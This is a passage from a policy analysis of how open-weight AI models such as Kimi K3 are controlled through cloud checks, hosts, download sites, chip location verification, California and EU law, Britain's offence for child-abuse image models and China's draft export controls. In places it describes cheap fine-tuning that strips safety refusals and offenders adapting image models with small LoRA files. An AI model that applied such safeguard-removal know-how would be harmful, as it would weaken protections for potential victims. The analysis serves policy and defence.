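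In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not adopted the rule by the end of 2025. The reporting duty would apply to training, so it would not cover someone who only downloads and runs K3. The Remote Access Security Act would give cloud companies another reason to find out who is using controlled chips from abroad.

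Customer checks would probably deter amateurs, but a professional could hijack someone else's account, as some attackers have already done. Others could rent from a company in a country without such checks, or buy the hardware.

Honest customers lose some privacy, because more companies hold copies of their identity documents and a journalist or researcher can no longer rent a powerful machine anonymously. The cloud company still doesn't learn what the machine is used for. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's programs and data, which a hospital that rents a server to keep its records confidential could not accept.

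### Hosts and Moonshot's licence

A host that sells access to K3 handles every prompt and reply, so it has almost as much control over its customers as Anthropic has over Claude's users. But each host decides separately how much of this control to use, so a user banned by one can go to another. Willison found seven hosts offering K3 through OpenRouter on the day of its release.

K3's licence lets anyone use the model internally or build it into a product. But a company that sells access to models as a service must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if its group's revenue has exceeded $20 million over any 12 months. Interconnected, a newsletter on the technology business, calls the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

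Moonshot has therefore kept some control over the companies through which most people will use K3. It could refuse to sign with a host, or make safety filters a condition. However, the licence seems to have a commercial purpose, and Moonshot can enforce it only against companies it can find and sue. The licence doesn't let Moonshot see users' prompts or switch a copy off. Z.ai gave up even this limited control when it released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence.

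Hosts pass conditions on to their own customers. The data company Databricks can suspend a customer's access to Kimi models immediately if it reasonably suspects a breach of its terms. Smaller firms also compete to host these models. Umans' *Kimi K3 from day zero* describes a host that served the model from the start without a partner deal.

Customers give up the most privacy here because a host can read everything. The host can promise not to store prompts, and that will satisfy many of them. But a host that keeps no records is unlikely to notice someone spending a week attacking a company's network in small, innocent-looking steps.

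### Hugging Face and other download sites

Hugging Face can see which files a visitor downloads, the visitor's network address and, if the visitor has logged in, their account. It can't see what happens to the model afterwards. It can remove a model or require people to register before downloading it.

In June 2022, Hugging Face restricted access to GPT-4chan and then disabled downloads, but people had already made copies and shared them elsewhere. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained the language model on posts from one of the internet's most hateful message boards. Hugging Face does not remove every copy of a model that its developer withdraws, and it still had a user's copy of VibeVoice after Microsoft withdrew the original. Casper and colleagues note that people have fine-tuned and shared thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

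The law mostly requires download sites to respond to complaints about illegal material. American copyright law gives them a strong reason to take down a file when the copyright owner objects. The EU's Digital Services Act requires them to let people report illegal content and to explain their removals. Neither law was written for models whose only problem is a dangerous capability.

People who cannot get a model from Hugging Face can try ModelScope, a similar site run by Alibaba in China. Moonshot's description of K3 links to it, and vLLM links to a version there for Huawei's chips. File-sharing networks are another option. At a gigabit per second, K3 takes about three and a half hours to download, and a copy fits on an ordinary two-terabyte disk. Someone who can't afford to run the model today can store it until the hardware gets cheaper.

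Compulsory registration would create a list of who had downloaded which models. The list would help a developer send out warnings, as the Apertus project does, but it could also expose a dissident who had downloaded a model to avoid a government's censored one.

### Chip makers and location checks

A chip maker knows who bought its chips but not what the buyer runs on them or whether the buyer has resold them. It can refuse a sale, and American export controls sometimes require it to. Smugglers get around these controls by buying chips through companies in other countries. Congress has been considering whether exported chips should include a way to check their location.

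The main proposal is the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025 by Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga. According to Legis1, it would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, beginning with location verification, and would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to impose the requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42–0. In June 2026, Huizenga (2026) filed an amendment with a more cautious version that starts with an assessment of which mechanisms could reliably show that a chip had been illegally diverted or accessed.

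*Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item republished by Senator Banks's office, reported in mid-July that the act and two other bills on chips for China would go into the Senate's annual defence bill, but that much about the defence bill was still unsettled. American law did not require location checks at that point.

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a signal. Data travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most about 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is farther away, because the network may just be busy.

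The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the act, argues that location checks can protect privacy and do not enable government surveillance. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy objects that the checks would give attackers new weaknesses to exploit in the chips. Even a secure system would reveal to somebody where each foreign customer keeps its AI servers, which is unlikely to be welcome to governments that run their own models to depend less on Washington.

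For open models, the larger limitation is that location checks can only find chips that are in the wrong place. A criminal renting 32 H100s in Ohio would pass, as would a spy agency using a legitimate data centre in Malaysia. The checks could make it harder for a Chinese developer to train K3's successor, but they would do little to limit the use of K3 itself.

### Smaller models and compression

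The hardware needed for the best open model has been rising. Moonshot says its models were the largest open ones for nine of the 12 months before K3's release. But the hardware needed for any particular ability has been falling, which matters more for dangerous abilities.

A newer, smaller open model can match or beat a larger one at a dangerous skill. DeepSeek's R1 needs nearly 700 gigabytes of memory, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released seven months later, runs on one chip with 80 gigabytes. A harmful version of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI trained still slightly outscored an updated R1 in SecureBio's biology tests. In hacking, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored far higher than K3 on ExploitBench, though it has about a quarter as many weights and was published only about a month after K3. Z.ai had trained GLM-5.3 on security tasks, so the score doesn't make it the better model overall, but an attacker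 may need only that one skill.

A rule based on the amount of memory a model needs would therefore go out of date. If a cloud company had begun checking everyone who rented enough chips to run K3, it would soon have missed people running GLM-5.3, which is better than K3 at building attacks and needs only about 380 gigabytes when compressed to four bits.

Compression can shrink K3 less than some other models because most of its weights are already stored at four bits. GLM-5.2, by comparison, shrinks to a quarter of its size when it goes from 16 bits to four. Two bits per weight would bring K3 down to about 700 gigabytes, but a model compressed that far may lose much of its capability. Engineers are also trying to combine quantisation with sparsity, which removes some of the weights altogether. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes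 one attempt for models of about K3's size.

### Running costs and hosts abroad

Open models were cheaper than closed ones in the long attack runs by the UK's AISI, but they did not always get as far. For a fairer comparison, the institute also measured costs on tasks that both models in a pair always solved. Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task, compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, compared with $0.28 for DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

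These are the developers' advertised prices, and the institute ran the open models on other hosts, so its actual costs may have differed. The prices are also for a shared service, where the host could in principle watch what users do. An attacker who insists on privacy has to rent whole machines, and Hyperstack's 32 chips cost $64 an hour, more than one of the institute's long attack runs with GLM-5.2 ($46). Criminals therefore still have to choose between low cost and privacy, but a group that extorts large sums from companies can afford the hourly rate and can run several attacks on the same machines at once.

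The United States can put pressure on much of the supply of computing power. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites an estimate that the country has 75% of the world's computing capacity. But the remaining quarter is far more than anyone needs to run one model on eight chips.

Some K3 hosting doesn't depend on American chips. 凤凰网 reports that on the day Moonshot published K3's weights, Huawei announced that two of its chip lines could run the model, and Alibaba offered it on a cloud system built with its own chips. Huawei's hardware is less convenient, since SGLang's guide calls for 32 Huawei A3 cards, compared with eight of NVIDIA's newest chips. Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, also supported K3 from the first day, as did the American hosts Baseten and Fireworks. The US government could order Baseten and Fireworks to stop hosting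 K3. To be sure of stopping Nebius, it would need Dutch help or a threat to the company's chip supply. Only the Chinese government could order Alibaba to stop.

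## Three legal approaches: California's shutdown clause, the EU AI Act and Britain's offence for image models

When thousands of people hold copies of a model, a legislature has to decide who is responsible for what those copies do. California's legislature put responsibility on the developer in SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The EU's AI Act also puts it first on the developer, but a company that modifies a model heavily can become responsible for its changes. Britain's Parliament has made it an offence to make, share or keep an AI model built or altered to produce images of child sexual abuse. The offence imposes no duties on the original developer, and it concerns models far too small to fall under the strictest duties in SB 1047 or the AI Act.

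### California's "full shutdown"

State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, the bill covered models whose training took more than 10^26 operations (single steps of arithmetic) and cost over $100 million. It was meant to prevent "critical harms", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. No open-weight model had then been trained with that many operations. Meta had used about 3.8 × 10^25 to train its largest, Llama 3.1 405B.

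The California Senate's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* required a developer to have "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began training a covered model. The requirement's effect on downloaded copies changed as the bill advanced. The April version, the California Senate's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a full shutdown as stopping the model, including "all copies and derivative models", on all computers in the custody or control of "a person". It was unclear whether "a person" meant the developer or anyone. If it meant anyone, a developer could not have lawfully trained a covered model and then published its weights, because it could not stop copies on strangers' computers.

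The bill passed the Senate by 32 votes to 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, 2024). Wiener then narrowed the clause. The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model, and stopping the model and any derivatives "controlled by a developer". A company that had published its weights would have needed to be able to switch off only its own servers.

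Open-model developers still objected, because other clauses covered the copies they could not switch off. A developer had to take reasonable care to build in safeguards that would prevent the model and its derivatives from causing or materially enabling critical harm, and could not release the model if the risk of such harm was unreasonable. Derivatives included exact copies and versions that other people had fine-tuned. Someone else became responsible for a fine-tuned version only if they had used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million on the fine-tuning. Lermen and colleagues had undone the safety training of a Llama model for under $200, so the original developer would have had to plan for practically every altered version in circulation.

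Rob Sherman, a vice president at Meta, warned lawmakers in a letter quoted by the European Audiovisual Observatory that the bill would "jeopardize open-source models relied on by startups and small businesses" and that it relied on "standards that do not exist". He was right about the standards; OpenAI did not publish its test of a maliciously fine-tuned gpt-oss until a year later.

However, SB 1047 required reasonable care, not a guarantee of safety. A developer that had tried hostile fine-tuning and found little danger could have published the weights and defended its decision. The bill would have stopped a release mainly where cheap changes could turn the model into real help for a mass killing, which was its purpose. A developer that was still unsure after testing would have faced a harder decision. If it hosted the model, it could tighten its safeguards later. If it published the weights,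 it would have to decide once, knowing that a court might judge the decision in hindsight. Although the bill's text did not treat open release differently, publishing a model would have been riskier under it than hosting the same one.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest and most expensive models, and wrote that "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". He did not base the veto on open models. The image models that the British offence addresses fit his description of smaller, specialized models, although SB 1047 was never meant to address the kind of harm they cause.

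### What SB 53 requires instead

A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since January 2026. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but drops the shutdown requirement, the duty of care over derivatives and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Developers must publish a report on each new frontier model when they deploy it and notify the state of critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks.

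An open-weight developer can do all of this. The law defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying" or combination with other software, so publishing weights counts as deployment and the report is due then. The framework must also cover how the company protects "unreleased model weights" from theft. This duty doesn't apply to released weights, which it would make no sense to guard once anyone could download them.

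Incident reporting works less well for open models. A company that hosts a model may find an incident in its own records, as Anthropic did with the break-ins it described in September 2026. Meta or OpenAI would learn of a similar incident involving a downloaded model only if a victim, a researcher or the police told them, and the law does not require them to know about incidents they have no means of discovering.

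New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, which take effect at the start of 2027, follow the same broad approach. The duties they impose depend on the size of the developer and of the model, not on whether the developer publishes the weights. None of the three states requires developers to be able to recall a model or forbids them to publish one. If a company's framework says that it will publish only models below a certain level of danger, California can enforce that promise, but the company chooses the level.

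### The exemption for open models in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Every provider (the Act's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) has four basic duties. It must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training data.

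Article 53(2) lifts the first two duties for models under a free licence that allows "access, usage, modification, and distribution", provided that the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's design and use. The rationale is that outsiders can then examine the model themselves. The other two duties remain because outsiders cannot tell from the weights what the developer trained on or whether it respected copyright. The training-data summary addresses the gap that Islam and Zaman found in developers' disclosures about pretraining, but it describes the data too generally for anyone to rebuild it.

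The European Commission said in its July 2025 guidelines that a developer loses the exemption if its licence limits a model to research, bars some commercial uses or requires large users to get a separate licence. GLM-5.2's MIT licence passes this test. Kimi K3's licence almost certainly fails, because large companies that sell access to the model must first reach an agreement with Moonshot.

The article ends: "This exception shall not apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risks." The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer can argue that its model nevertheless poses no such risk. The Commission can designate a smaller model that is unusually capable or widely used.

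A common estimate of the operations needed for pretraining is

6 × N × D,

where N is the number of weights in use for each token and D is the number of tokens. The six is made up of about two operations per weight to produce the prediction and four to work out the corrections. The larger of the first Apertus models had 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24, a little under two-thirds of the European threshold. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights at a time, so it would pass 10^25 after 16 trillion tokens but would need 160 trillion to reach California's 10^26. Developers now commonly use tens of trillions of tokens, so K3 probably counts as a systemic-risk model in Europe and falls below the threshold in California. Reinforcement learning adds to the total, which makes the second conclusion less certain than the first.

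### Duties that outlast publication

Providers of systemic-risk models have four further duties under Article 55, whether or not they publish the weights. The table shows how publication affects each of these duties and the two basic duties that still apply to providers of open models.

| Duty | Before the weights are public | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Have a copyright policy and summarise the training data | The developer can do this fully | No change |
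| Evaluate the model, including by attacking it | The results can change or stop the release | The developer can still test its own copy and other people's versions, but the results can only inform warnings and later models |
| Assess and reduce systemic risks | The developer can filter data, add safeguards or keep the model hosted | New measures affect the developer's own service and future versions, and otherwise depend on users adopting them |
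| Track and report serious incidents | The developer can monitor anyone who uses the hosted model | The developer depends on complaints, researchers and the press |
| Protect the model against theft | The developer can guard the weights | Nothing remains to guard |

The last point is explicit in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can use to show compliance. Its signatories need to secure a model's weights only until they publish or delete them. They also do not need to secure a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. One company's release can therefore lower the security that Europe expects of its competitors, which is consistent with judging danger by marginal risk.

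Under the Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations, which may be before training has begun. According to the preamble, this notice is especially important for models that the developer plans to publish, because compliance measures "may be more difficult to implement" after release. That wording understates the difficulty of monitoring users or withdrawing the model once it has been published.

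The deadlines also depended on when a model came out. The duties applied immediately to models released after August 2, 2025, such as gpt-oss, which OpenAI published on August 5. Older models, including the original DeepSeek R1, have until August 2027, when few people will still have a reason to use R1.

### When a modifier becomes responsible

Someone who modifies a general-purpose model can become its provider under the EU AI Act, but only for the modification. The new provider must document what it changed and which new data it used, while the original developer remains responsible for the rest. The Commission's guidelines suggest that a modifier becomes a provider when the modification uses more than one-third of the computation used to train the original model. If the modifier can't find out that figure, the guidelines suggest using one-third of the relevant legal threshold instead.

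Hardly anyone who fine-tunes a model comes near using a third of its original training computation, the threshold for becoming its provider. DeepSeek pretrained R1's base model on 14.8 trillion tokens with 37 billion weights in use at a time. That took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of which is 1.1 × 10^24. Perplexity used 40,000 prompts to remove R1's political censorship. If each prompt and its answer came to 5,000 tokens and Perplexity trained on them three times, the work took about 1.3 × 10^20 operations, roughly 1/8,000 of the threshold. People who remove the refusals from gpt-oss also use far less than a third of its training computation.

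The Commission chose computation as its criterion because it is easy to measure and spares thousands of small developers from paperwork. Computation is a poor guide to danger, however, since a change that requires little of it can remove all of a model's refusals. California's SB 1047 had the same weakness, but it would have kept the original developer responsible for such changes. Under the European guidelines, the original developer must consider in advance how others might misuse or alter a systemic-risk model, but nobody counts as the provider of the altered version itself.

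Other parts of the Act can still apply to whoever uses that version. A company that builds a product on it is the provider of an AI system, and has heavy duties if the system does something the Act treats as high-risk, such as sorting job applicants. The Act also forbids some uses, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. But people who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as users under the Act, so running an altered model at home is mostly a matter for national criminal law.

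The guidelines also shift responsibility when a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people may use its model. A company that nevertheless builds the model into a product for Europeans then counts as the model's provider. Meta has excluded European companies and residents from the licence for some of its Llama models. A European firm can't rely on a developer that has excluded the EU to have done the compliance work.

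### What the Commission could do about existing copies

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules. Under Article 93, it may ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". If the provider refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

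For a hosted model, this could work like the American order against Fable 5, though more slowly and with more procedure. For an open-weight model, the effect depends on whether the Commission asks the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer can restrict or withdraw the model by closing its own service to Europeans and deleting its download page, but it cannot recall the weights. The Act defines recall, for AI systems, as a measure that aims to get the system returned to the provider, taken out of service or disabled, and a developer can do none of these to other people's copies. Article 93 concerns providers of models, so it gives the Commission no power over a person who merely keeps a copy.

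A request from the Commission that a developer withdraw a model would still have some effect. Large European companies would probably stop using the model, since their lawyers and insurers would question continued use. Hosts in Europe would have a strong reason to drop it, and the developer would think carefully before publishing a successor. But regulators mostly have reason to fear other users, such as criminal groups, and a group with a copy of GLM-5.3 could keep using it.

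The power is more useful in the gap between a model's hosted launch and the publication of its weights. That gap was 11 days for Kimi K3, 12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and two weeks for GLM-5.3. The Commission could in principle use the power to ask the developer to withhold the weights, but it would need evidence of a serious risk, and evaluating a model and discussing the results with the developer could easily take longer than two weeks. The Act's early notice requirement gives the Commission its best chance, because it could begin those discussions while the model was still in training.

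That depends on the developer's cooperation. DeepSeek at first told Italy's data-protection authority that European law did not apply to it, and a Chinese developer with no European office or revenue could give the Commission the same answer. A research group that earns nothing in Europe and publishes its weights on a Chinese site would have very little to lose by refusing, while Moonshot and Z.ai have more to lose because they sell access to their models abroad.

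### Altered image models and child abuse material

The models discussed so far generate text and were expensive to train. Image models can do serious harm at a tiny fraction of the size. Stability AI, a British company, released the weights of the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, after about 150,000 chip-hours of training on A100s. At a typical speed, that is roughly 5 × 10^22 operations, or 1/200 of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk and 1/2,000 of California's threshold. It is also below the 10^23 operations that the European Commission uses as a rough minimum for calling a model general-purpose.

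The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity legally permitted to examine child sexual abuse material, has tracked offenders' use of such models since 2023. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) describes open models as offenders' "tool of choice" because they run privately, accept any request and have no effective moderation. Offenders fine-tune them with LoRA, a technique that adds a small correction to a model's weights. Some of these corrections let a model reproduce a particular child's likeness. The correction files are small enough to share easily, work offline, and can take as little as 15 minutes to make on an ordinary computer.

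In December 2025, IWF analysts found 202 altered models on a single dark-web forum. Some imitated identified victims of past abuse, and others imitated child actors or young athletes. The charity has also found free, downloadable models that offenders had trained on images of a girl it calls Olivia, whose abuse ended when she was eight. She is now in her twenties, and people are still making new images of her. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* mentions a web page with links to models of 128 named victims, and notes that some offenders sell such models at a considerable profit.

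According to the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*, the charity confirmed 491 reports of realistic AI-generated abuse material in 2025, up from 193 in 2024. It counted 3,443 videos, up from 13. The IWF warns that these figures depend on where its staff look and what the public reports. Much of the material stays on private machines or in encrypted groups, where nobody counts it. The IWF says the wider availability of open video models in 2025 may also have contributed to the increase. Its analysts say they have seen people move from making still images to making videos, though the charity does not record this.

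The IWF's account of why offenders prefer open models suggests that central control deters some of them. On some forums, members advise each other not to use hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, because they fear that the provider will keep records and that they will be traced. The forums ban people who try. This fear seems to deter offenders more than it did the hackers in Anthropic's September report, at least among offenders who are careful about their anonymity. Others are less careful, and the IWF also found abuse images on hosted chatbot sites, some of which members of the public had reached through social media advertisements.

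Developers can make image models safer before release, but the older weights remain available. Stability AI filtered sexual images out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022, and users who disliked the change kept the earlier version. A year later, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory examined the dataset behind Stable Diffusion and confirmed that it included links to more than 1,000 known abuse images. He could check because the dataset was public. Its maintainers took it offline and later published a cleaned version, but this did not change the models people had already downloaded.

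The capability lag, which is very important in hacking, hardly matters for this harm because an offender does not need the best image model. Models already in circulation produce pictures that IWF analysts often cannot tell from photographs. The abuse would continue with these existing files even if every developer stopped publishing weights.

### The British offence

It was already a crime in Britain to make, possess or share AI-generated child sexual abuse images, but it was not a crime to possess a model altered to make them. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* closes that gap for England and Wales, and the government has planned the same offence for Scotland and Northern Ireland. The section forbids anyone "to make or adapt a thing for use for creating" these images, or to possess, supply or offer to supply such a thing. The maximum sentence is five years in prison.

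A "thing" includes "a program, information in electronic form and a service". The definition therefore covers a full set of altered weights, a small LoRA file that works only when combined with an ordinary model, and a website that runs an altered model for paying customers. The offence also covers acts that British nationals and companies commit abroad.

The words "for use for" make the offence depend on a model's intended purpose. Stable Diffusion can produce abuse images, but Stability AI did not make it for that purpose, so owning the standard version is legal. According to the government's factsheet, the offence "will not criminalise AI developers" whose models others misuse. Responsibility falls on whoever adapts the model for that purpose. That person can be imprisoned even if the change took only 15 minutes on a laptop, which would be too small to count under the European guidelines.

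A defendant can avoid conviction by proving that they were sent such a model without requesting it and did not keep it for an unreasonable time, or that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what it was. The second defence does not cover people who made or adapted the model. Other defences protect criminal investigations, the intelligence agencies and the media regulator Ofcom. An internet company that stores users' files is not liable if it did not know about the model and removes it promptly on finding out, so a download site does not have to inspect every upload.

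Courts will still have to settle some difficult cases. Many hobbyists fine-tune image models to produce adult pornography, and some of those models will also generate illegal images of children on request. The wording of the offence suggests that a prosecutor must show what the maker adapted the model for, not only what it can do. The file name, training images and advertisement will often make this purpose obvious. A maker who destroys the training images and describes the model blandly will be harder to convict.

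The offence was not yet in force in late August 2026, when the official statute website still labelled section 72, *Child sexual abuse image-generators*, as prospective. The Act became law on April 29, but most of it takes effect only when ministers set a date. According to the law firm DWF's guide, *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the first group of provisions took effect on June 29 and others would follow in stages. A related offence covers tools that create fake intimate images, usually of adults. The Home Office issued guidance on it to the police in October, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

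Other jurisdictions have moved more slowly. The IWF reports that no US federal law expressly bans these models, though prosecutors can charge people who produce the images. One federal district court has held that the constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material. The EU has been negotiating a revised directive on child sexual abuse, and the IWF's *Charity urges for ‘zero tolerance’ of ‘dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse* calls on legislators to use the directive to ban the altered models as well as the images. Until they do, a person can move a model file to a server in a country where it is legal, but a British user who downloads it would still commit an offence once the British law is in force.

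### Finding offenders and testing models

Police can enforce a criminal law without the developer's cooperation, but they have to find the offender. A model running on a disconnected computer produces no network traffic for them to detect. Investigators will mostly discover altered models on machines they seized for other reasons, or by watching the forums where people trade them. Sellers are easier to find than private users, because they have to advertise and take payment.

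The Act also lets border officers make travellers unlock devices that the officers reasonably suspect contain abuse material. A scan takes about 15 seconds and looks for images already in a police database, so it would miss newly generated ones. Nothing in the government's description suggests that it looks for models.

Another part of the Act addresses the risk that developers would commit a crime by testing whether their models could produce abuse images. The government's announcement, *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*, sets out a power for ministers to authorise AI developers and charities such as the IWF to run these tests. The tests matter most for open models, since a developer that finds a fault before release can still retrain the model or withhold it. The IWF welcomes the change but points out that companies have no legal duty to run the tests before release or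 to share the results.

### Whether the same approach could work for hacking

Britain could make it a crime to possess altered image models without interfering with legitimate work, because the models have almost no lawful use. Only authorised testers and investigators have a good reason to own a model trained to produce abuse images of a named child.

A model without refusals that is good at hacking is different, because security staff need one to test their own systems or, as at Hugging Face in July 2026, to investigate a break-in. If Parliament banned possession of such models, many defenders would lose them, while criminals who already break the law would keep theirs. British law on hacking tools has long depended on intention instead. The Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply any article, including a program or data, "intending it to be used to commit"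 a computer crime. That wording could already cover a version of GLM-5.3 that somebody had tuned for extortionists, but it would not affect a security company with the same weights.

Prosecution comes after the harm, or at best after the preparation. That is tolerable for image abuse, terrible as each case is, because many people commit many separate acts, and the police prevent some of them each time they remove a seller or forum. Prosecution would be a weak defence against a group that needed only one copy of a model for a single attack on a power grid or release of a pathogen. Members of such a group may not expect to survive, so the threat of five years in prison may not deter them.

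## Export controls on weights: China's draft and the US exemption for published models

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some large models. Under the draft, a Chinese company would need a licence to install a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers, but not to let that customer use it through an API. The controls would not cover weights that are already public. A company would need a licence to publish new ones, but would get it almost automatically. American export law exempts published technology altogether.

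### What the draft covers

China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) proposed in Announcement No. 48 to add 40 technologies to an existing export catalogue: 23 in AI, 12 in solar power and five in biomedicine. The previous version, translated by CSET as *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), separates prohibited technologies, which companies may not export under any circumstances, from restricted ones, which go through a review. In August 2020 China added recommendation algorithms to the catalogue, which gave Beijing a say over any sale of TikTok's American business.

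The new draft prohibits 14 technologies and restricts 26, according to the ministry's answers to questions about it, reprinted in 金融界's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026). The prohibited group includes AI that writes malicious code and keeps altering it. 华尔街见闻's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026) lists two more prohibited items: models trained on China's "core data" (a legal category for the data that matter most to national security and the economy) and high-performance agents built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. The restricted group includes AI that helps find software flaws and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the design of certain advanced AI chips.

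The body of the notice gives no size limit for models and leaves the technical details to an annex. According to *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), from the business news group Caixin, the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion weights. China Money Network's *China’s Proposal to Restrict Export of AI, Chip, and Solar Technologies* (2026) gives the same figure and adds that certain leading capabilities could also bring a model under the restriction. The capability test is less well supported than the size limit because only China Money Network reports it, and that outlet mostly repackages other reports. Neither account mentions a limit on training computation, the measure that California and the EU use.

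A limit of 2 trillion weights would cover Moonshot's Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8, which has 2.4 trillion according to Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026). It would not cover Z.ai's much smaller GLM-5.3, although that model is better than K3 at building attacks on software. The entry on finding software flaws might still apply to GLM-5.3 if officials decide that a general model trained on security tasks counts as flaw-finding technology.

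### Registration while the rules are a draft

The prohibitions and licences in China's draft were only proposals, so the headline of Chan's *China implements 'necessary' restrictions on AI, chips and solar power exports* (2026) is premature. But from October 16 until the revised catalogue comes into force, a company must register with the Ministry of Commerce before it exports any technology on the draft list, even if the export had already begun.

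Three kinds of transaction require registration: transferring ownership of the technology to someone abroad, licensing Chinese technology for use abroad, and letting a foreign party take over the technology's owner. The ministry can add others. The company names the recipient, the destination country, the technology's purpose and the expected price. It also decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The ministry says it wants to learn how much demand there is for such exports and to guard against risks.

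This procedure suits a sale to one customer better than an open release, because a file that anyone can download has no single recipient or destination to put on the form. On November 4, during the consultation, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model well above the reported size limit. The licence lets people abroad use the model, so Moonshot may have had to register. Whether or not it did, the draft did not prevent the release.

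The consultation closed on November 15. The ministries published the draft of the catalogue's previous revision on January 2, 2025, and the final version more than six months later, on July 15, according to CSET's translation and Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*. At the same pace, the AI controls would become final around the end of April 2027, so a final version before the end of 2026 would be unusually quick. Companies have to keep registering in the meantime.

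### Why remote use falls outside the controls

The ministry's test is whether restricted technology moves from China to another country. If a customer in Brazil uses a Chinese model through an API, only prompts and responses cross the border, but installing the model in São Paulo moves the weights across too. *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (谢 and 黄, 2026) reports how the ministry applies this test to different ways of doing business abroad. The table compares the ministry's answers with American practice.

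| How a restricted model reaches foreign users | China's draft | US export rules |
|---|---|---|
| API, app or website | Not an export | Not an export under the Commerce Department's past advice, but its June 2026 order required a licence |
| Weights on the developer's own cloud abroad | An export, with an automatic licence | No general licence requirement for weights, though the department can impose one by letter |
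| Weights on a foreign customer's machines | An export that needs an ordinary licence | The same |
| First publication of the weights | An export, with an automatic licence | No licence |
| Weights that are already public | Outside the controls | Outside the controls |

A state that wants oversight has good reason to prefer API access, because the Chinese company keeps central control of the model and Chinese officials can tell it how to use that control. Once a foreign bank has the weights on its own servers, an order from Beijing to stop using them has no legal force in the bank's country. Hosting the model on the developer's own cloud abroad gives the state less control than a domestic API but more than releasing the weights, since the company still runs the machines but the host country's government could seize them.

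The line also suits Chinese companies commercially. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report, notes that it could let DeepSeek and Alibaba keep expanding abroad while giving Beijing more oversight of sensitive transfers. A foreign customer who uses an API keeps paying the Chinese supplier and depending on it. Governments that want to run their own models to avoid a foreign "kill switch" would need the licence that is hardest to get.

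The draft does not stop foreign laboratories from distilling a hosted model or foreign criminals from misusing one. Lightweight versions that run on a user's device do give foreign users the weights, but the ministry also exempts these, probably because it considers them too weak to matter.

But the aim of keeping control does not explain the treatment of open releases. A company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model for one bank in Singapore, even if the bank guards the weights carefully, but only an automatic licence to release the same weights to the whole world. The ministry says exports under an automatic licence could go ahead more or less as soon as the company reports them. Once the weights were public, they would fall outside the controls, and the company could install them for the bank without any licence. A developer that expected trouble getting an ordinary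 licence would therefore have a reason to publish.

An automatic licence still has some use to the government because officials learn of a release in advance and can intervene, even if they seldom do. The licence would presumably not be available for prohibited technologies, so a model trained on core data could not lawfully be made open. The ministry's answers leave unclear what counts as "open source". A strict official could say that Kimi K3's licence does not qualify because it sets conditions for large hosts.

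### From the July talks to the October draft

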